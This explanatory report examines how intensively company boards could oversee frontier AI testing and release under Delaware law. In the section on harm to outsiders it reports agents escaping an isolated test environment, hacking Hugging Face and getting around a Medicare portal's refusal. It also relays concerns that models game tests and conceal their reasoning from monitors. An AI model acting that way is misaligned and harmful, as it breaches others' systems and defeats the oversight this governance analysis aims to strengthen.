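# Intrusive board oversight of AI product development: what it would require and where its limits lie

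## What does a board of directors do, and when is its oversight intrusive?

A board of directors is the group of people legally responsible for directing a company. In most large American companies, the board appoints the chief executive, sets broad limits, approves the biggest transactions and monitors results. Management (the chief executive and other officers) runs the company day to day and decides what it builds and sells. Some people argue that this leaves too much to management when the product is a highly capable AI model, and that directors should help decide how the company tests the model, whether to release it and who may use it. Oversight is intrusive when directors take part in particular product decisions like these, beyond setting policy and receiving management's reports. "Intrusive" here describes how involved the board is and implies no judgment about whether that is wise.

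### From shareholders to chief executive

The law of the state where an American company incorporates governs its internal affairs, and many companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove one director or the whole board, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, meaning that directors' terms end in different years, they normally need a cause. The board picks the chief executive, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's business decisions. Shareholders also vote on some major transactions, but they cannot order the company to withdraw a product they dislike, so their remedy is to elect other directors.

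One sentence in section 141(a) determines what the board may do with its authority. A Delaware company's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The Delaware General Assembly adopted the present wording in 1974, in *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Delaware Code*. The Delaware State Bar Association's *Commentary On Legislative Proposals For The 127th General Assembly* (1974), written by the lawyers who drafted the change, explains that officers and employees could already carry out the directors' duty to "manage" and that the amendment merely made this explicit. It adds that directors usually set policy and have officers conduct daily operations.

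Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law provides that a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, which permits the board to delegate but does not require it to. A board may therefore decide for itself whether to release a product. The full board need not even meet to do so, because the statute lets it give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its powers over the company's business. Nothing in section 141 sets a point at which oversight becomes intrusive, and where people see such a point, it comes from custom.

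When directors make decisions, they owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's interests and not their own, and care requires them to inform themselves of material facts before they act. If they meet both duties, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption against second-guessing a decision that turns out badly. According to *The Delaware Way*, a court will find a breach of care only in something like gross negligence, and even then the company's charter may spare directors from paying damages.

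### The monitoring board

Gilson and Gordon (2019), in *Board 3.0*, describe the typical board of the 1950s and 1960s as advisory, made up of the company's own officers, friends of the chief executive, and people from its law firm or bank. That model fell out of favor after the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt with a board unaware of its troubles, after conglomerates grew too unwieldy for their managers to run, and after companies in the 1970s were found to have paid bribes abroad and made illegal campaign contributions at home. The monitoring board replaced it. Most of its members are independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material tie to it or its managers. Their task is to judge management's performance on the shareholders' behalf.

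According to Gordon's *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, the share of independent directors on large public company boards rose from about 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005. Stock exchange rules now favor independent directors too. Under New York Stock Exchange guidance (NYSE, 2021), a newly listed company subject to the majority-independence rule has one year to comply.

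The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, averaged 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 were independent. On 65% of these boards, the chief executive was the only director who was not independent. The boards met 7.1 times a year on average. Directors of American public companies surveyed in Spencer Stuart (2024) reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board work, including preparation and travel. That is about six working weeks, and many of these directors have other jobs.

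Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditors, the compensation committee sets executive pay, and the nominating committee looks for new directors. Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found an audit committee at every company they covered and the other two at nearly all. S&P 500 boards most commonly have four committees. Science and technology committees are emerging as boards confront AI, but roughly 60% of information technology and communication services companies have three committees or fewer, which leaves little room for one devoted to the risks of a product.

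The chief executive works for the board, yet the board learns most of what it knows from the chief executive. According to Gilson and Gordon, management shapes the agenda and selects the material, and the directors' main source of outside information is the share price. They call such directors "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Their example is JPMorgan Chase, whose revenue went from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $99.6 billion in 2017 while its board shrank from 24 directors to around a dozen. The essay argues for a new kind of board and relies more on illustration than measurement (a bigger bank also has far more internal auditors). Its point about share prices still applies strongly to AI, because a share price gives directors little information about whether a model is safe, and directors of a company whose shares do not trade lack even that.

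### Bodies that are not the board

AI companies may also have an advisory ethics board, which lacks a board's powers despite its name. Its members are outsiders whom the company invites to comment. They are not directors, so they have no vote, and management can decline their advice or stop asking for it. Renaming the group would not make it a board committee, because under the Delaware Code only directors may sit on one.

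The employees in a management safety group often run the tests themselves and know a model far better than any director. But they work under the chief executive, who can ordinarily overrule them.

An outside trust can have the power to choose a company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, is a body of financially disinterested trustees who can appoint and remove a majority of the company's board. Delaware law allows this because a charter may give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Such trustees choose the people who decide on a release but do not make that decision themselves.

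An outsider might instead seek a direct say by contract, though the law on such contracts has shifted. In 2024 Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held that a shareholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis violated section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute by taking too much authority away from the directors. The legislature soon amended the statute to permit many such agreements. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late. Business Law Today's *Current Month (January 2026)* (2026) notes that the court did not address the section 141(a) question.

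### "Noses in, fingers out"

Directors have a maxim for dealing with management, "noses in, fingers out". In *Board Oversight of AI*, Giunta and Suvanto explain it as staying informed about the company's key risks and asking insightful questions, while leaving operations alone. A post on the law firm Perkins Coie's website takes a stricter line, saying that the chief executive manages the business and nobody on the board should try to. It describes the board's two main jobs as hiring the chief executive and setting strategy, but concedes that reality is "more nuanced".

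Barker, in *Danger*, uses "overreach" for directors who cross from governance into business management, and warns that it can damage trust between directors and managers, but he also asks whether the maxim is becoming archaic. Basinger (2013) writes in *All hands needed on the governance deck, and noses, too* that she has come to despise the maxim. She agrees that meddling in operations is bad form, but objects to the idea of an impenetrable line between governance and administration.

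AI makes it harder for directors to oversee management without taking over its decisions. Giunta and Suvanto want directors to follow the use of AI across the company, potentially down into individual functions, while leaving management's decisions to management. Gregory thinks directors should take the same general approach to AI as to other matters they have delegated. Both pieces are mainly about companies that use AI, and a company whose whole business is building the most capable models is in a different position. The maxim's distinction between knowing and doing also leaves a gap, because a director who can stop a release but cannot order one is somewhere between the two.

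### How a frontier model reaches customers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developing one begins with training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numerical settings using enormous quantities of text and other data. Further rounds of training shape how it responds to requests. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work, take place during and after training. Next, the company may use the model in its own work and systems, often before anyone outside has used it, a step known as internal deployment. Release makes the model available to the public or to selected outside users. For as long as the model is on sale, the company also decides which customers to accept, what kind of access to give them (a chat service, a connection for their own software,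 or a copy of the model itself), and what to charge.

Each step is a separate decision, and a board can oversee some closely and others loosely. It might insist on approving internal deployment but never review prices.

### Six levels of involvement

The scale below runs from the least to the most board involvement in a particular decision. It is this report's own, as neither Delaware law nor boardroom custom provides one.

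1. *Being informed.* Management decides and tells the board, before or after the fact.
2. *Setting limits.* The board fixes general conditions in advance. Management decides each case and judges whether it meets them.
3. *Checking independently.* The board gets its own evidence about a particular case from people who do not answer to management. The decision remains management's.
4. *Holding a veto.* Management decides, and the board can stop or reverse the decision. If the board does nothing, the decision stands.
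5. *Giving prior approval.* Management proposes, and may not proceed until the board or its committee agrees. If the board does nothing, nothing happens.
6. *Directing the work.* The board itself decides what to test, release or sell, and on what terms. Management carries it out.

Larkmoor is an invented company whose new model is much better than its last one at finding weaknesses in software. Because this ability would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, Larkmoor has added safeguards meant to block attackers. Its safety group tries to defeat them 200 times and succeeds 9 times, or 4.5%. The chief executive wants to release the model to every paying customer on 3 March, ahead of a competitor.

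If the board is only informed, directors see the 4.5% and the launch date on a slide in February. They can ask what an attacker might do with one of those nine successes, but they decide nothing, and the chief executive is accountable to them for the outcome. The directors are accountable for whether they had any working way to hear about such risks, under what Delaware lawyers call the duty of oversight.

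Suppose instead that a year earlier, before this model existed, the board barred the general release of any model whose safeguards testers can defeat in more than 5% of attempts. Management now tells the directors that the model passes. If harm follows, the chief executive is accountable for applying the limit honestly, and the board is accountable for choosing 5% and for letting management measure compliance.

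Now suppose a board committee hires outside testers who report only to it. They take longer over the job and get through in 31 of 200 attempts, or 15.5%. The chief executive still decides whether to release the product, and she could argue that the limit referred to the company's own test, or that the outside testers had help no customer would get. The directors can press her, rewrite the limit or, in the extreme, dismiss her. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts chosen with reasonable care, but it is hard to see how a director could rely comfortably on the 4.5% figure after reading the 15.5% one.

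If the committee also has a veto, management must notify it ten days before launch, and it can refuse. In this example, two of its three members are travelling, nobody calls a meeting, and the model is released on 3 March. The chief executive is accountable for the release and the directors for not stopping it, which would be hard to explain because they had already received the outside result.

Under prior approval, the same evidence and the same travelling members lead to the opposite result, and the model stays unreleased. The delay need not be long, because a committee can act without meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically, but a divided committee has to meet. If the members agree to the release, they have made a business decision of their own. They are responsible for how they judged the evidence, while management is responsible for its completeness. Courts would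 probably defer to the members' judgment, even a poor one, if they were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith.

At the sixth level, the committee writes the plan. Larkmoor will release the model to forty vetted security firms, at a price the committee sets, while engineers rework the safeguards and the outside testers test them again. To do this well, the directors need to know nearly as much as the safety group. They are also almost solely responsible for the result, because the chief executive can fairly say she followed instructions, and the directors made the decision they were supposed to monitor.

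Being informed and setting limits are ordinary oversight, while a veto, prior approval and direction of the work are intrusive. Independent checking is on the border. Audit committees review the work of outside accountants every year, and this is considered ordinary. But a test that the board commissions on one model just before launch goes beyond receiving management's reports, so it counts as mildly intrusive. Even without a formal veto, any Delaware board can stop almost any release by instructing the chief executive or replacing her. A board with a veto (the fourth level) differs from one that is only kept informed (the first) because it learns of the release in time to act and has an established procedure for stopping it.

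## Why might high-stakes AI need more than ordinary oversight?

For most products it is sensible to leave the decisions to managers. Anyone who wants directors to go further with frontier models has to explain why these products differ. The argument runs like this:

1. The worst harms from a highly capable model would fall on people outside the company.
2. Some of those harms would be permanent.
3. Test results leave room for dispute about how dangerous a model is.
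4. The managers who interpret the results gain from release.
5. Public rules lag behind the technology.

If these premises are all true, managers should not be the only people who judge whether a model is safe enough to test, use or sell. The events of 2026 support some of them much better than others.

### Harm to outsiders

If a new soft drink fails, the loss falls on shareholders, who have a vote. People outside the company don't, but they have little need for one in this case. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 affected outsiders who had more reason to want a say.

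In July, OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". Geo News reported in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that an agent (a model that takes a series of actions on its own to complete a task) escaped and reached the internet. It then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in pursuit of its testing goal.

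The other breach happened earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information. The agent got around the refusal and saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* adds that OpenAI spotted the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

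Both breaches happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a board that reviewed only public releases would have had no reason to consider either. The week before the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved an OpenAI model.

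Managers already have reasons to avoid harming outsiders, since a company that does so can face lawsuits, prosecution, lost customers and a falling share price. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers before writing new AI laws. Bad publicity seems to have had some effect at OpenAI, which found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident made headlines.

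But liability and reputation put pressure on a company only once somebody finds out about the harm. Australia's own systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach, so the government depended on OpenAI to report it. The pressure also weakens as the harm grows. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so if an accident did ten times that much damage, the victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. Liability and reputation therefore work reasonably well for incidents on the scale of the Medicare breach, but poorly for a catastrophe.

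### Permanent harm

Neither of the two breaches was a catastrophe, and the case that AI could do permanent, large-scale harm rests on forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made one in September when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

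Christiano's reasoning starts from AI that can do all the work of AI research. Such systems could improve their successors very quickly, and the successors would do even better research. Meanwhile, developers train agents to collect as much reward as possible, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of superintelligent AI built with today's methods, and that most people could then die.

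He calls his figures subjective beliefs, and a reader can dispute every step. He thinks full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Still, a board that heard of a 4% chance of bankruptcy within the year would want to discuss it, and bankruptcy is much easier to recover from.

Withholding AI can also cause permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a useful medical tool remains unreleased. The Hugging Face breach is a smaller example of the harm caution can do. Leading American models could not tell defenders from attackers and refused to process the data the company needed to analyze the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, thought attackers could carry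 out such breaches with technology already available well beyond the frontier labs. If he is right, holding back one model might do very little to prevent them.

A company can end a delay at any time, but it cannot recall a model once outsiders have copies. Waiting is therefore valuable, though only if the company learns something in the meantime. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a month's delay costs the public $1 billion in benefits, and that the model has a one in a thousand chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. If another month of testing would catch the danger half the time, the delay saves $1 billion and breaks even. If the tests would catch it one time in ten, the delay saves $200 million, which is less than it costs.

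### Disputed evidence

Larkmoor's two tests of the same safeguards disagreed, and real companies have had comparable trouble with their most important results. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. On 1 September, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI said that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity, but that the company would still release the model broadly soon, at first limiting the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI therefore slowed down when it was unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and planned a broad release after concluding that it had. Both decisions may have been right, but the test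 result did not determine either.

Anthropic had difficulty measuring how much its models were speeding up its own research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had set a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of progress possible in one, and it said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends well below and well above Anthropic's threshold.

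METR could not settle the matter even with this access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's researchers as admitting that their understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as more information arrived. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

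The model may also mislead its testers. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI question whether their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays two of the employees' worries, that models rewarded in training for passing tests can learn to game them, and that the most advanced systems reportedly conceal their reasoning and give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but it did not survey staff and so cannot show what share of them agree. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

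Ambiguous evidence is normal in business, though, and doesn't by itself justify taking a decision away from the people who know most about it. A part-time director will not interpret a disputed test better than the safety group that ran it. But ambiguity leaves room for judgment. Even a manager who badly wanted to launch would be constrained by a clear failure, but could choose the more convenient reading of a disputed result without lying to anyone.

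### Who interprets it

In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings, so their managers had strong reasons to show investors fast-growing businesses. Some employees told Axios they fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this pressure has distorted any particular judgment, but METR's work on the August risk report comes closest to a test.

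METR read the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

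This is good evidence that a company's account of its own models can be too reassuring, but weaker evidence that self-interest caused the error. Honest researchers could have reached the same figure from such unclear evidence. Anthropic had also invited the reviewers in, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down during their review.

Managers do not always choose the convenient course. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, and in September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Anthropic's August report raised the company's own estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also included an embarrassing admission that for eleven months the company had run 133 million contractor chats without the filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon (The Next Web, *Anthropic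 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

This candor deserves credit, but it is voluntary, and outsiders cannot see what a company leaves out. The company also sets the terms of outside reviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration. A separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company redacted nothing.

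Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions on acceleration make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is serious, because speeding up rivals would worsen the risk METR was measuring. But it is only a reason not to publish the evidence, and someone independent could still read all of it in confidence.

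### Rules that come late

Drugs and aircraft raise many of the same problems as high-stakes AI. A drug company knows more about its drug than anyone else, gains from selling it, and can kill people if it is wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before the company sells it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Someone who accepts the argument so far could reasonably conclude that AI needs a similar regulator and that more work for directors is a distraction.

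This is hard to fault as a long-term answer, but it does not help much with a model that is ready now. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Some rules do apply already, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the California act mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it does not make them wait for anyone's approval. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which suggests that adequate ones do not exist yet.

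High-stakes AI may need more than ordinary oversight partly because of the industry's conduct. A New York legislator complained to Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Another reason is that AI changes quickly, which can make private rules outdated as well as public ones. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A limit that a board set in 2023 would be just as outdated, so directors who want to set limits and then leave each case to management would have to revise those limits often.

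### Who could do the checking

These premises suggest that someone who gains nothing from release should see all the evidence, including the parts the company cannot safely publish, and that managers should have to answer that person's objections. The checking has to start with internal tests, since that is where the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches happened.

A board fits this description only in part, because directors ordinarily answer to shareholders, who gain from release, and not to Hugging Face or the Australian public. A public agency would be more independent, and an outside evaluator with secure funding and a right to publish might be too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both endorsed giving independent evaluators access like an employee's.

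The board's members can already ask for unredacted documents and stop a launch without a new statute. METR saw what Anthropic chose to show it, and Mowshowitz quotes its disclosure that in a small number of cases the company withheld relevant information as too sensitive. The board is therefore a reasonable place for an independent check while nobody else has the power to insist on one. If an agency could see the same evidence and stop a dangerous test or release, directors would have little further reason, on this argument, to make those decisions themselves.

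## What does the law already require of directors?

Delaware law mostly does not require a board to check on a frontier model independently of management, although the board can. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning about the company's central legal risks, and they must not knowingly ignore what they learn. How they respond to risks that don't involve breaking the law is almost entirely up to them.

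### The duty of oversight

The duty is usually named after Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s after prosecutors accused it of illegally paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. In 1996 William Allen, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for reporting to the board on legal compliance, even if nothing has made them suspicious.

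The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Kathaleen McCormick, who now heads the Court of Chancery, restated the rule in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), a ruling on the drug maker Teligent. Directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to set up any reporting system, or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have, which usually means ignoring warnings. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job.

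Lawyers call that state of mind bad faith, and it is much worse than carelessness. A director who skims a safety report and misses the point is careless, while one who realizes that nobody tells the board about safety, and is content to leave it that way, acts in bad faith. Directors seldom admit to this, so according to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) these cases usually depend on what a court can infer about their state of mind from external evidence.

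Bad faith also determines whether directors can be made to pay damages themselves, because a charter clause can protect them from paying for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, and *Caremark's Fractured State* explains that such a clause would therefore have defeated even a credible claim. Stone v. Ritter moved oversight into the duty of loyalty, where no such clause applies. The distinction is sensible. Shareholders may well agree to bear the cost of honest mistakes, since few people would otherwise serve as directors, but directors who could knowingly neglect the company without consequence would owe it very little.

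Because oversight now falls under the duty of loyalty, shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, and they rarely can. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", a phrase that *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes in its account of a recent dismissal.

Most of these suits are derivative, meaning that a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money the directors pay. Outsiders harmed by the company must bring their own claims under other laws. The duty of oversight therefore protects the public only as a side effect of protecting the company, which is a serious limitation if the main worry about AI is harm to outsiders.

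### Boards that heard too little

For two decades courts dismissed nearly all such claims at the first stage. That changed, for a while, after the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in Marchand v. Barnhill, which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* recounts that in early 2015 Blue Bell's managers learned that samples had tested positive for listeria, a bacterium that can kill. The directors found out only after managers had begun a limited recall. Three people died, and Blue Bell eventually recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

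Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and an outside safety auditor, regulators scrutinized it closely, and executives regularly reported to the board on operations. The Court of Chancery thought this amounted to a reporting system, even if a poor one, and dismissed the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) lists the gaps at board level: no committee oversaw food safety, no process required managers to report on it, and the minutes recorded no discussion of it. The directors heard about food safety when managers chose to tell them. The court held that the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

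The ruling only let the suit continue. The case went to trial in early 2026, and in April Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported that the directors' testimony had surprised the court but that they would very probably win. No judgment appears to have followed yet. Surviving dismissal can still be valuable without a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that a privacy suit against Meta's directors settled after its trial had begun.

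The Teligent case shows unusually clearly what happened inside a company without a reporting system, because the administrator of its bankruptcy brought the suit and had management's emails. At this stage the court takes the complaint's facts as true. In September 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Teligent's main laboratory unannounced and wrote to the company about five significant concerns. The board met within a week. Before the meeting, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, suggested mentioning the inspection in the slides. The chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, objected that "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going". Neither the slides nor the minutes mentioned the inspection.

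The minutes contain no discussion of the FDA's concerns until more than a year later, when Grenfell-Gardner told the directors that he expected no effect on future approvals. In 2019 he and a plant manager discussed walling off one area before inspectors returned. By 2021 the agency had sent nine letters, including a formal warning that Teligent's manufacturing failures made its products "adulterated". The audit committee met 30 times between 2017 and 2021, but FDA compliance does not appear in its minutes. Teligent went bankrupt in October 2021.

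On 2 September 2025 McCormick allowed the claim that the directors had no reporting system to proceed, calling the facts "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". She dismissed the claim that they had ignored warnings, because management had chosen what to tell them and how to frame it, and she could not reasonably infer that they had understood how serious the letters were. Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson must still answer a claim that they ignored the warnings, because officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery issued a short letter ruling, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026).

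### A board that heard enough

Clovis Oncology had no drug on the market and was testing a promising treatment for lung cancer. Under its trial rules, a patient's tumor counted as responding only after a further scan confirmed the response. The company published a higher success rate by including unconfirmed responses, and its shareholders later sued the directors for letting this continue.

Unlike Teligent's board, the Clovis board had made a committee specifically responsible for compliance with FDA rules, and directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. In October 2019 the Court of Chancery therefore dismissed the claim that there was no reporting system. It allowed a second claim, that the directors had ignored warnings, to proceed because the reports were detailed enough to alert them.

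Comparing Clovis with Teligent does not show that directors are safer if they avoid asking for detail, because Teligent's directors are defendants too. The board at most risk is one that knows about a violation and does nothing. An informed board that responds has a strong defense. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over a door plug that blew out of a Boeing aircraft. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* explains that the suit failed because the board had robust reporting and had used its judgment about what to do with the reports.

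### Risks that break no law

Citigroup lost billions on securities tied to subprime mortgages, and its shareholders sued the directors for missing signs that the housing market was in trouble. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the main oversight claims. It distinguished failing to notice fraud or other illegal conduct from failing to see that a legal investment would turn out badly. If directors could be liable for the second failure, judges would have to decide how much risk a bank should take.

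The court reached a similar result over SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 hackers, whom the American government linked to Russia, hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that thousands of customers installed. Shareholders accused the directors of neglecting cybersecurity, and the court dismissed the suit in September 2022. Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) treats the case as an example of the general rule that claims about business risk usually fail unless the company has violated the law. The judge left room for an exception in what he called "an extreme hypothetical".

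More recently, the court ruled in favor of the directors of B. Riley Financial, a financial company. According to Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026), the court found that oversight duties concern a company's internal compliance and do not require its directors to detect wrongdoing at other firms, even where the company has a lot of money at stake.

These limits would matter in a suit over an AI model. If criminals used Larkmoor's model to break into a hospital, its shareholders would be complaining about outsiders' wrongdoing, and the directors would probably win unless Larkmoor had itself broken a law. If Larkmoor's own agent broke into the hospital during a test, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face, the shareholders would have a better argument, since the company might be responsible for an illegal intrusion. But they would still need evidence that the directors either knew they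 had no way of hearing about such tests or had dismissed earlier incidents.

### Decisions and expert advice

The duty of oversight covers what directors fail to do. When they make a decision, such as launching, postponing or refusing to release a product, the business judgment rule applies, and anyone who sues must rebut its presumption before a court will consider whether the decision was good.

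This protection covered the directors of Market Basket, a family-owned grocery chain, when they removed their chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. He had run the company profitably for nearly two decades but resisted the board's oversight and awarded about $15 million in bonuses without its knowledge or approval. The directors also heard that managers linked to him were organizing a walkout. They suspended him and then dismissed him, and the Court of Chancery upheld their decision in April 2026. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* notes that the directors could act on credible risks without waiting for harm. Demoulas had to prove bad faith and failed to do so, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule*.

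A board would therefore have a strong legal position if it dismissed a chief executive for hiding test results. The same should be true if it delayed a profitable model because of a disputed test, provided it studied the evidence and could explain how the delay served the company. That explanation should not be difficult, because a disaster would drive away the company's customers and might destroy the company.

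Directors cannot run the tests themselves, so they also need to know whose information they can rely on. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts. It protects reliance on an expert only for matters that the directors reasonably believe to be within that person's expertise.

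*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, considers how this applies when a company relies on AI to monitor its own compliance. Matera argues that directors need not understand how a model works internally, but they must keep asking whether their reliance on it is reasonable. He suggests that they watch for signs that the monitoring has failed, such as a falling number of alerts or whistleblower complaints about problems the system has not reported. Directors of an AI developer could apply the same advice to evaluations. If every internal test looks reassuring while outside testers keep finding problems, the directors should doubt the internal tests.

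Section 141(e) reduces the legal pressure on a board to gather its own evidence. Directors who receive a safety report from competent staff and have no reason to doubt it can rely on it. They have more reason to doubt after an outsider finds a mistake, as METR did when it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Even then, asking management for a convincing answer would probably be enough.

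### Should the duty go further for AI?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none appears to have done so since. The nearest case, described in Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024), involved a telecommunications company whose parent had allegedly pooled customer data to train AI. The court dismissed it because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue first would be futile, a standard requirement in derivative suits. In 2026 Chancellor McCormick ruled against a company's inflated claims about its AI, but that was a fraud case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

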